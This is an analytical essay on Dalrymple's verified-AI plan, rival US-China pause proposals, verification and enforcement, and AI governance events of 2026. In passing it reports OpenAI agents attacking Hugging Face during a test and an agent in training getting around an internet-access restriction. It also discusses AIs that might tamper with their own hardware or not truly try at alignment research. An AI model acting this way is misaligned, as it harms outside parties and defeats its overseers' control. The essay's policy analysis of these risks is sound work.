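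The safe path is also more complicated to monitor than a simple ban. Members need very capable models to search for controllers and certificates, so they may have to allow large training runs, and a member could then secretly use one of these models without the gatekeeper. Petrie and colleagues describe a hardware feature that might help. It could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices with particular safeguards in place could run it. Members might make the proof checker one of those safeguards, so that a new controller could leave the device only with a valid certificate. This would connect the proof to the hardware, but only for models trained inside the system.

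The coalition would depend on ordinary detective work for everything outside it. Both proposals start with the supply chain, because few factories can make advanced AI chips. Aarne and Petrie want a register of those factories, some of their equipment, the relevant chips and the data centres, with random inspections of each. Scher and colleagues would add mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, information from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Their inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips at first, and tamper-resistant devices would later reduce the need for visits.

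Intelligence agencies would also watch AI researchers for signs that they had moved to a secret project, and study satellite images for unexplained buildings. Aarne and Petrie mention the discovery of hidden nuclear facilities as a precedent, including Operation Outside the Box, in which Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Israel acted before international inspectors had seen the site, so the case is not an encouraging example of how states settle such suspicions.

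The same report concedes that it would be quite difficult in practice to prove conclusively that no government has a secret data centre, particularly because governments may be able to make companies falsify their records. Scher and colleagues think their measures would be enough if states adopted them today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken them. They also accept that inspections may leak sensitive information. In the grid example, A may be able to hide its controller from B with a zero-knowledge proof, but B's inspectors might still learn about the controller if A admits them to the data centre where it runs.

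Imperfect monitoring can still be useful. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model in which an agreement is stable if its members detect cheating early enough to keep the cheat's chance of winning the race at 75% or less. The members must also put the risk of catastrophe without coordination at 10% or more, and must not value winning much more than 1.5 times as highly as the existing balance of power. It is easier to show that inspectors would notice a large project within months than to show that no secret project exists.

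### Who would act on the evidence?

Ammann writes in the May 2026 thesis that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Her examples are a regulator that accepts a company's safety case and a team that builds on another team's verified component. In both cases, the party relying on the proof has a reason to do so and can usually go to court if it was misleading. Between A and B, the decision would be made by political leaders who cannot follow the mathematics and have to rely on their own scientists and spies. If the scientists find A's certificate valid but the spies report a suspicious building, the leaders will probably give more weight to the spies' report.

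B also has to decide what to do if A's certificates stop arriving. If the hardware only verifies, A can withdraw whenever it likes, and B can respond with sanctions, threats or a project of its own. Petrie and colleagues also describe a stricter version in which the chips enforce the rules themselves. Several major states would have to approve any change to those rules. A chip might need an approved update every three months or so, and would stop working without one.

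This would make the agreement much harder to break, but A would then run its power grid on chips that other governments could disable by withholding an update. Petrie and colleagues recognise that states might see binding rules as violating their sovereignty, and that a global system for controlling computing power could invite abuse. They suggest that verification alone may be more stable. Even under the strict version, a state that can make its own chips could gradually leave by producing ones without the guarantee processor, but a state that has to import them could not.

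## Would the members accept the cost and the delay, and would a pause do instead?

Members that intend to keep their word still have to give up money, time and performance for safety, a loss that AI safety researchers call an "alignment tax". Kolly and Segerie put a high alignment tax first in their list of criticisms of the Open Agency Architecture. Training a policy inside an enormous world model would be slow and expensive. They wrote in 2023 that the major labs would therefore have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation took a lot of computing power.

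In his roadmap in the same document, Dalrymple asks the labs only to invest more in the architecture, and there is no stage at which they agree to stop. Asking them to stop would be asking for much more, because a lab that stops for a year gives its customers and investors a reason to move to one that carries on.

### Why the halt would come at a bad time

The labs could not complete the halt early. Kolly and Segerie expected AI systems to draft the world model by going through about two million scientific papers, only a handful of which would contain crucial information. They thought this would take more ability than publishing at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They also thought that once an AI could publish there, it could begin to improve itself by doing the research that produces its successor.

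If they were right, any lab with an AI good enough to write the world model could also use it to speed up its own AI research. The lab would have to use the AI only for the world model, just when using it for research had become most profitable. Suppose two of three leading labs do this for a year, while the third uses its AI for research and doubles its rate of progress. The third lab ends the year two years ahead, measured at the old rate. This is why Kolly and Segerie concluded that the plan needs "robust global coordination" and warned that it could fail quickly if AGI arrived early or one major lab refused to join.

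They compared the plan with OpenAI's approach at the time, which was to have AI systems help solve the alignment problem. They thought this approach might be more realistic because an AI could help with alignment research well before it could write a model of the world. But they also expected near-AGI systems to do much of the work that made Dalrymple's plan look impossible in 2023. That expectation now looks fairly sound, since by November 2025 Dalrymple himself expected general-purpose AI to provide many of the necessary capabilities without ARIA's help. However, better AI helps only with the technical work. It gives the third lab no reason to stop, and probably makes stopping harder.

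### How large is the bill?

Dalrymple's comparison with the Large Hadron Collider, which cost roughly $5 billion to build, covers only the world model, not what the members lose by waiting. In the model he published in 2024, the safe path keeps about 0.66 of the value of unconstrained AI. A large company or a government could find $5 billion far more easily than it could give up the remaining third of that value.

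The figure drew objections even as an estimate for the world model. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry wrote that calculating how quantum mechanics affects the movement of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide takes days on hundreds of processor cores. Kolly and Segerie accepted that nobody could simulate a whole room molecule by molecule. They expected the model to include fine detail only where it mattered, so it would cover the chemistry of a robot's surroundings only if somebody was doing a chemistry experiment there. That would save an enormous amount of computation, but the modellers would have to know in advance where the detail matters.

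Another commenter asked about an AI that might tamper with the computer it runs on. The world model could hardly list every undiscovered flaw in the computer's software. Engineers could verify the whole machine instead, but the commenter doubted that a verified computer would be as cheap as an ordinary one. If it weren't, the comparison with the collider would look wrong. Somebody replied that the training process could penalise any action that might exploit an unknown flaw, so nobody would have to find the flaws. This would make the model cheaper to build but the AI less useful, because training would also discourage many harmless actions that nobody can prove harmless.

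A sceptical reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation, writing in 2024, found the objection about computers convincing and thought it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the collider. The reviewer also doubted that accepting the tax was politically feasible, even if everything else worked, but gave no argument for this. A reader of Dalrymple's thesis supplied one. This reader described the thesis's minimum of 5% of the value of unconstrained AI as a 95% tax. The reader suspected that people would not adopt safe AI voluntarily at that rate, and that a worldwide enforcement regime would therefore have to stop them from relaxing the constraints.

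Some people suggested cheaper versions. One commenter thought Dalrymple was aiming for more than 95% confidence, and that developers could reach about 80% by using a less precise model and testing the AI in many different simulated worlds. In a later review, one of the two people who wrote the explanation suggested that the plan could "decay gracefully" into traditional software engineering without formal verification. A company's shareholders would be easier to persuade of either version, but a rival state would be harder to persuade, because it could no longer check the result by running a small program and would have to judge the other side's engineering instead.

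The two reviewers disagreed about the plan's prospects, but both wanted small prototypes. The sceptic expected them to fail and so wanted to see them early, but added that many people would find a working one very surprising. The more sympathetic reviewer said that the complete lack of prototypes was the main obstacle to recommending such plans to policymakers. ARIA later invited researchers to build some and included Atari games among its suggested environments. A verified AI that plays Atari games would prove little about the cost of modelling the world, but it would at least show a minister what the money and the delay were meant to achieve.

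### Would a failed attempt be harmless?

The members might accept the cost and the delay and still get nothing. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, expected such a failure to be discovered before deployment, which would make it "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Kolly and Segerie similarly argued in the plan's favour that, if it failed, it would not destroy the world through an AI race.

Whether this is true depends on what rivals do in the meantime. Dalrymple had in mind the coalition's own deployment. If every serious developer has stopped and the attempt fails, they lose some years and can try something else, although they would then be very close to AGI, with idle data centres and a reason to hurry. If some developers never stopped, one of them may deploy an unverified system before the coalition finishes its search for a proof.

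One of the hypotheses is that proofs could become feasible "soon enough" for an "implementation-adequate coalition", meaning one with enough members to carry out the plan, to benefit from switching to them. The members will probably find out in their own laboratories if the mathematics is too hard, but they may not find out that the proofs will come too late until a rival's AI is already running.

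A failed attempt can also make a later accident more likely, because the developers who take part are likely to be the more careful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful lab's mainstream AI would cause a catastrophe 30% of the time and a careless lab's 60% of the time. If they race as equals, the overall risk is 45%. Now suppose the careful lab spends two years on verified AI, gives up, and returns to the race with only one chance in four of winning. The risk becomes

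0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 60% = 52.5%

The flop has added 7.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe without the coalition deploying anything.

The careful lab may still have good reason to try. In a comment collected on his profile page, *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple (davidad) put the architecture's chance of working in time at only about 30%, and added that he would love humanity to have a more feasible plan. If success reduces the risk to 0.6%, his figure for a safe design, then a 30% chance of success lowers the overall risk in the illustration from 45% to about 37%. The attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above about 14%. Trying is therefore a reasonable bet, but many of the people who would suffer if it failed had no say in whether to make it.

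### If the coalition can stop everyone else, why not simply pause?

If the plan needs most of the world to hold back, its supporters have to explain why holding back would not be enough. The objection has four steps:

1. A certificate does not restrain an unverified AI that somebody else builds.
2. The members are therefore safe only if everybody else stays off the mainstream path until the defences are ready.
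3. A coalition strong enough to ensure this could instead stop all dangerous AI development, its own included, without needing a world model or a bargaining solver.
4. A coalition too weak to ensure it may see an outsider finish first, and its certificates will not help.

Verified AI would then be unnecessary for a strong coalition and insufficient for a weak one.

The second step is too strong, because some defences, such as vaccines and software repairs, protect a country whatever its neighbours do. Scher and colleagues consider relying on such defences noble but inadequate. They expect AI to produce at least some weapons for which attack is easy and defence is infeasible. Even where defenders would eventually win, they think attackers may gain the advantage first. For instance, AI could be able to break into critical infrastructure before anybody has used AI to secure all of it.

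The need for proofs would lengthen this gap, since attackers don't need a certificate before they act. Defence without universal membership is most convincing against a small group with a stolen or outdated model. It is less convincing against an outsider with an unrestricted superhuman AI, who might use methods that the members' world model does not contain.

Another problem with the objection is that most coalitions would have control over outsiders for a while, rather than permanently or not at all. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause on others, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They don't know how long it would then take to reach superintelligence from that level, so these figures are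 the shortest time a coalition might have.

These leads may be shorter than the time verified AI would take. Kolly and Segerie's halt lasts at least a year, so the United States alone might lose its lead before it ended. The two countries together might get through the halt, but Dalrymple expects a safe period of ten years, so they would still have to recruit or restrain other developers for most of the decade.

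Suppose a coalition can hold everyone else back for twelve years. If it merely pauses, the race resumes in the thirteenth year, and the only protection is whatever alignment researchers have found in the meantime. If it builds verified defences in ten years, they will be in place when its control ends. If the defences take fifteen years, a pause would have taken less work and been just as effective. Verified AI is therefore most valuable to a coalition that can hold others back long enough to build the defences, but not indefinitely.

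### A pause needs an end

A pause is unlikely to last for ever. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, 16 H100 chips, the most their agreement would allow outside monitored sites, could in five years do what takes about 3,900 today, and in ten years what takes nearly a million. Sudden advances make the rate less predictable. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved roughly as much computation as two average years of progress.

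This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips, though they regret having to. Suppose the restrictions slow progress to a third of its old pace, so that a threefold gain takes three years instead of one. After ten years, the 16 chips would match about 620 of today's. That is far fewer than a million, but the agreement still weakens with time.

Scher and colleagues list conditions that might allow the restrictions to end, including an alignment research field that has been solving relevant problems for years, a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. Nobody knows how long this would take. They also acknowledge that the agreement might break down first. Leaders would then have to weigh the risk of somebody else's secret project against the risk of building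 a superintelligence themselves.

Verified AI could give those leaders a third choice. A failing pause would be much less frightening if the defences were ready, and the gatekeeper might also be a suitable design for the monitored project. Automated alignment research is another possible way out, and Scher and colleagues accept that it might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now. They object to relying on it because the first AIs to do this research might be unable to solve the problem, or might not be trying to. A proof checker offers some protection against an AI that isn't trying, but not against a badly chosen specification.

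Supporters of verified AI can also rightly argue that its earnings would help keep members from leaving, but the effect is modest in Dalrymple's own model. At an accident risk of 50%, the earnings he expects lengthen the safe period that players tolerate by about four years. The real difference may be smaller, because a pause would also allow some earnings. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, people could continue to use existing AI models and develop narrow ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

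The work on verified AI might end the members' control sooner. They would be running near-AGI systems that a spy could steal, and their engineers would be learning how to make such systems more efficient. A pause keeps such systems from existing. To slow the leaks, Kolly wanted to keep the formal models out of public view, but he recognised that secrecy makes it harder to coordinate internationally and to invite many researchers to help. He thought open publication might be acceptable if training an AI inside the simulation was so expensive that no other group could afford it. In that case a high tax would protect the coalition, but the protection would slowly disappear as costs fell.

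### How would a halt led by the United States and China differ?

The proposal by Scher and colleagues is useful for comparison because they are specific about the terms that Dalrymple left open.

| | Dalrymple's plans | Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First members | AI companies in the 2023 roadmap; a British institution and its partners in the 2024 thesis | The United States and China |
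| Enforcement against outsiders | Not specified | Export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, other means of disrupting a project |
| AI that members may use | Superhuman AI inside verified systems | Existing models and safe, narrow applications |
| Duration | Under 15 years in the 2024 thesis | As long as necessary, possibly decades |
| Exit | Defences reduce the risk from rogue AI to an acceptable level | Reliable alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project |

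The proposed halt would start with the two countries that lead AI development, because it would soon fail without either. Both would sit on the agreement's governing Executive Council, which would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Other countries would get security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and might face sanctions for refusing. This is less fair than a bargain among all the world's stakeholders, but it would be much quicker to negotiate. A country with little influence over AI would have little influence over the halt, but it would also have to agree to less than it would for a deployment. Members would be agreeing to leave something unbuilt, whereas Dalrymple's members have to agree on what a very powerful system should do to the world.

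Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the agreement they propose, which centralises AI infrastructure and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because whoever builds an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and one to ten people could end up controlling it. Dalrymple's coalition would spread that control more widely, but its members would still have superhuman AI while outsiders had none, whereas under a successful halt nobody would have it.

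For the United States, however, this equality is a reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American lead. Under Dalrymple's agreement, the bargaining solver would let a leading country convert part of its lead into a larger share of the benefits, as in the earlier example of an unequal race. A president choosing between the two agreements might find Dalrymple's easier to defend at home.

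The length of a halt is a different problem. Scher and colleagues believe that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. In Dalrymple's model, a player who puts the risk at 10% tolerates a safe period of only about two years. By the same formula, a player would accept a 30-year halt with no earnings only if it put the risk at about 79% or higher. The model treats extinction as no worse than never benefiting from AI, so it is a poor guide to what governments ought to do, but it may be a fair guide to how an impatient government would behave. Scher and colleagues do not expect states to comply from immediate self-interest alone, so their proposal needs sanctions, which Dalrymple's thesis hardly mentions.

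A coalition could not easily adopt both plans. The halt is designed to take effect before anybody builds an AGI that can automate AI research. If Kolly and Segerie are right about what the world model requires, the Open Agency Architecture needs more advanced AI than the halt would permit. The halt would also limit training runs to about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, so members could not train even a model of that size to search for policies and proofs.

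Members may be able to stop training general-purpose AI and still work on verified systems, if the models they already have can draft a world model and find certificates. The halt allows people to continue using those models, and signing it a year later would leave them with better ones. A controller for an electricity grid might qualify as a safe, narrow application. A policy for the whole planet presumably would not, so members would have to renegotiate the agreement before they could train one, though they could do so without a race going on around them.

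### Could smaller states go first?

The 2024 thesis starts instead with Britain as the pioneer and a preference for partners whose citizens are exempt from British research vetting. Apart from the United States, most of these countries are middle powers, rich enough to fund research but without the leading AI companies. They give up little by joining, since they were unlikely to win a race anyway, but for the same reason their restraint does little to reassure the United States and China.

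Scher and colleagues would include on their council states with "specific leverage over AI development", and some middle powers have it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Japan supplies materials and equipment that chip factories depend on. A group of such countries could threaten to withhold supplies from anyone who refused to negotiate. Cutting off supplies would take years to have its full effect, because existing chips would keep working. The threat would also invite retaliation. ASML's machines contain American parts, and many of these countries depend on the United States for their defence.

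Without coercion, a middle-power coalition can do much of the preparation, such as building the modelling tools, writing specifications, trying out bargaining procedures and using verified systems at home. None of this requires the superpowers' permission, and the tools would be ready if the superpowers later changed their minds. Scher and colleagues similarly propose to begin with confidence-building and transparency, and to approach the full halt in stages. But a coalition without the leading developers cannot prevent unsafe AI from being built elsewhere, as Dalrymple's plan requires, or carry out the pause that might replace that plan.

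### Does the plan assume cooperation or create it?

Dalrymple believed his plan would make cooperation easier, and Kolly and Segerie agreed that an ambitious common project is easier to pitch than a slowdown. They also thought the plan could attract more supporters than plans that address only accidents, because it would deal with misuse as well.

A finance minister with no interest in runaway AI may still want a cheaper electricity grid, and a security minister may worry about terrorists with access to AI. But the proposal would also require the labs to stop scaling for at least a year. The organisers could postpone discussing this, as the roadmap does, but a partner who hears about it late may feel misled.

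The argument also assumes, as Dalrymple stated, that leaders already believe the race carries a significant risk of existential catastrophe even if they win it. He was more optimistic than some that this belief was widespread among the relevant people and that the rest could come to share it. A common project gives leaders who hold this belief a better way to act on their fear than a pause does. But neither the bargaining solver nor the certificates give other leaders a reason to stop, so they would probably go on racing.

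Labs would have to hold back before most of what makes cooperation attractive arrives, including the shared benefits and the proofs that members can check. The 2024 thesis improves on the earlier plan on this point, because a team can demonstrate a verified grid controller before asking any lab to stop. The demonstration would give the organisers some evidence to support that request, but they would still have to ask every leading developer to stop at about the same time.

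The sympathetic reviewer by then thought international coordination was "an even bigger bottleneck" than expected. Politicians were not seriously considering even a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, and the reviewer thought the whole plan would probably not happen in time. The reviewer added that every other plan faces this obstacle too. That is fair to Dalrymple, though some plans require more of the parties than others. A pause requires them to agree on what not to build, and to keep agreeing for as long as it lasts. The Open Agency Architecture requires most of the same restraint and also an agreement about what to build and for whom, but it offers a way for the restraint to end.

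## Have governments and labs moved towards such a coalition?

Dalrymple's coalition needs leaders who believe that racing is dangerous, labs willing to hold back, an agreement between the United States and China, and a body to implement it. Events in the second half of 2026 are relevant to all four. AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests, company heads asked governments to slow them down, and Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the technology at two summits. Most of this is too recent to tell whether it will last.

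### Who believes that racing is dangerous?

In Dalrymple's model, rivals have to know of each other's fears. A state therefore counts as having moved towards a coalition only if its government has taken a public position and acted on it.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% or 20% chance that AI would end humanity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an Axios conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The typical researcher is less worried, judging by the survey that Roussel and colleagues cite. Musk's and Amodei's figures are below the 34% that makes a ten-year safe period worthwhile in Dalrymple's model. But they are estimates of the overall danger, given the precautions each man expects people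 to take, so either might put the danger from an unrestricted race a good deal higher.

People inside the labs seem to have become more worried since. According to an Axios report reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote on 30 November that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if people could no longer understand it.

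None of these people speaks for a state. The nearest thing to an official estimate comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November in which AISI's directors told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. This supports Dalrymple's assumption that even a developer with no close rival would be in danger.

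The next day Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a tipping point. He read out the institute's conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, which its directors believed but called "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham took a public position but gave no probability, and Britain is not one of the two states whose choices matter most.

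The American position has shifted but remains unclear. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on 26 September Trump compared warnings about AI to climate change and other supposed "hoaxes", and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Eight weeks later he told reporters that super intelligence, his preferred name for the technology, "may be too super". According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi has called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep it under human control. Neither president has said that his own side could win the race and still suffer a catastrophe, which is the belief Dalrymple's argument requires.

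### What have the labs promised?

The 2023 roadmap required a joint investment by the labs, and Kolly and Segerie added a halt of at least a year. A lab that fully accepted the plan would promise to use superhuman AI only with a valid certificate.

The roadmap's organisers had wanted a public position paper with famous signatories. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, was such a paper, but on a different subject. In it, 1,171 employees of AI companies warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing this research, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. John Schulman,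 the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Rivals in a stag hunt need such common knowledge to cooperate. However, the signatories did not commit their employers to anything.

Their employers followed in September. Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on the 12th, and the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could help any coalition by telling rivals whether a pause was real, but admitting them does not commit a company to stop when they object.

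A few days later, Huamani and Chan (2026) wrote in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the profit motive and Trump's opposition stand in the way of a coordinated slowdown. The profit motive has since become stronger for at least one lab. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. It therefore now has shareholders who can sell if it falls behind. OpenAI put off its own listing while it worked on safety.

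Both companies have also stopped some of their work. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported.

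Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pre-training its next flagship model. Pre-training is the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. He said no incident had caused the delay and Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them. But smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News.

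The companies gave something up to make these pauses, so the pauses are better evidence of concern than an essay, but they are short. If every American lab stopped for six weeks while Chinese labs carried on, the Americans would lose about a quarter of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate. Each company stopped on its own and decides for itself when to start again. None offered to stop for longer if its rivals did too, which would have been closer to the conditional promise a coalition needs.

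Amodei and OpenAI's leaders asked more of governments. In the second part of his essay, also dated 30 November, Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Under his proposal, regulators could block training or a release. Altman and Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would have labs prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

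This partly resembles the gatekeeper, since the evidence of safety would come before the more powerful system. But they do not appear to use "prove" to mean mathematical proof, and a lab might satisfy such a rule with the evaluations and red-teaming that Dalrymple considered inadequate. Amodei's 90-day pause is also much shorter than the safe period in the 2024 thesis, which is about ten years. No lab has committed to proof-based deployment in any of these statements.

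David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large labs could afford to comply with the rules and start-ups could not. He has a point about cost, and some of the companies asking for rules would benefit from fewer competitors. But exempting small developers would leave out the downloadable models that some safety advocates worry about most, because users can remove their safeguards.

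Kolly and Segerie predicted that a halt would come just when AI was becoming most useful for AI research, and AI now seems to be reaching that point. According to Faisal, the AISI letter includes OpenAI's estimate that its research agents did work in September worth about twice what it pays its researchers, excluding equity. Anthropic's measurements show that AI was leading about a quarter of its research and development by August. A lab that stopped using AI for research would therefore give up far more today than in 2023.

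### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a joint accord with deadlines at the White House on 29 September, promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, as Kanchwala (2026) explains in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. At the event, the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

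The companies met officials again on 3 December to set deadlines. By the end of the year, each is to hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models, partly to ensure that the models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same day (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

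If the companies meet these deadlines, the accord will give them some practice in being open to outsiders. But it does not limit what anyone may build, each company hires its own auditor, and the White House has described no penalty for missing a deadline. An auditor can also confirm that a company has a monitoring system without knowing whether that system would contain a superhuman AI.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

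For Dalrymple's purposes, an agreement between the two leading states would have to name the systems that neither will build or use outside verified limits, allow each state to check on the other, and last for years. Regular talks between officials about how to meet these requirements would be a more modest sign of progress.

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, before Xi came to Washington (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*). By 26 September, the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The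 two governments also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. That same day, Trump told reporters he would "rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot".

The stronger player in Dalrymple's model behaves this way when it doubts its rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader that pauses fears a catastrophe. A president who compares that fear to a hoax has no reason to give up any of his lead to avoid one.

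Whether the exchange due by November took place depends on whether the presidents' own conversation counts as one. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for about an hour on the 19th. News reports up to early December describe no separate session of officials and no exchange of testing methods.

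Trump said afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence and would not allow it. The next day he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but did not explain what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

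The presidents' most specific agreement, as Bessent described it, was that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article notes that Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the wider rule would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

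Even a strict version of this rule would do little to end the acute risk period. A general could personally approve every strike on the advice of an unverified AI. A rule about military operations also would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking part in a company's test.

Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described would let the race continue, so it is easier to reach than the one Dalrymple wanted, which would replace the race. It may still prevent some accidents.

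The race continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and China objected. Under the bargaining formula, the restrictions might win the United States a larger share of any agreement, but they also give China a reason to think that Washington would rather win the race than reach one. Enforcing the restrictions might still help a future coalition, because a government that wants to stop foreigners renting chips has to find out who is using them, and inspectors would need the same information.

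### Who would carry out an agreement?

A coalition would need a body with members, money and the right to inspect AI projects or run its own. The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any existing candidate. Under its AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them, and restrict or withdraw a dangerous one from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives American companies that want European customers a reason to comply. But the Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, not to prove that their models are safe. It also gives the Commission much less control over a model that a company uses only for its own research in California or Hangzhou.

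Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to build advanced AI in a shared public laboratory, which would be closer to Dalrymple's consortium. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published a plan for one in 2025. The European Commission has used the comparison for less ambitious projects. In February 2025 it applied the phrase to a scheme to build very large data centres that scientists and companies could share. That November it launched RAISE, a pilot to give European researchers better access to computing power and data. These projects could help Europe compete, but they would not give their members any say over what private labs build. No group of governments has yet founded a joint laboratory to develop AI instead of racing.

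In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple hoped Britain would pioneer international collaboration. Burnham now wants it to do so, though his plan does not include the gatekeeper. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to negotiate a "Manchester compact" for its leaders to sign in November 2027. The compact would require developers to keep AI under human control, be open about its risks and let independent experts assess their precautions. AISI is due to propose technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

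The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact would not have to start with allies and recruit their main rival later. But the G20 has no permanent staff and cannot force a member to keep a promise. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until November 2027. The institutes that might do the technical work are also small. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million a year. Both budgets are tiny beside the sum Anthropic raised in a single share sale.

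Also in November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and the White House sees no immediate and widespread threat, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. The fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs that rivals might use to check each other's AI also depend on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. An agreement meant to last ten years would therefore need a way to replace its cryptography when an AI finds a weakness, and members would have to decide whether to trust certificates issued before the discovery.

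### How much closer is the coalition?

There is a fair case for optimism. Within about eight weeks, Trump went from wanting no change to promising joint guardrails with China. KJZZ reports that he did so under pressure from growing technology outages at home, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. Britain had more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Governments may be learning from small disasters what researchers could not convince them of beforehand. An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods are also sensible places to start.

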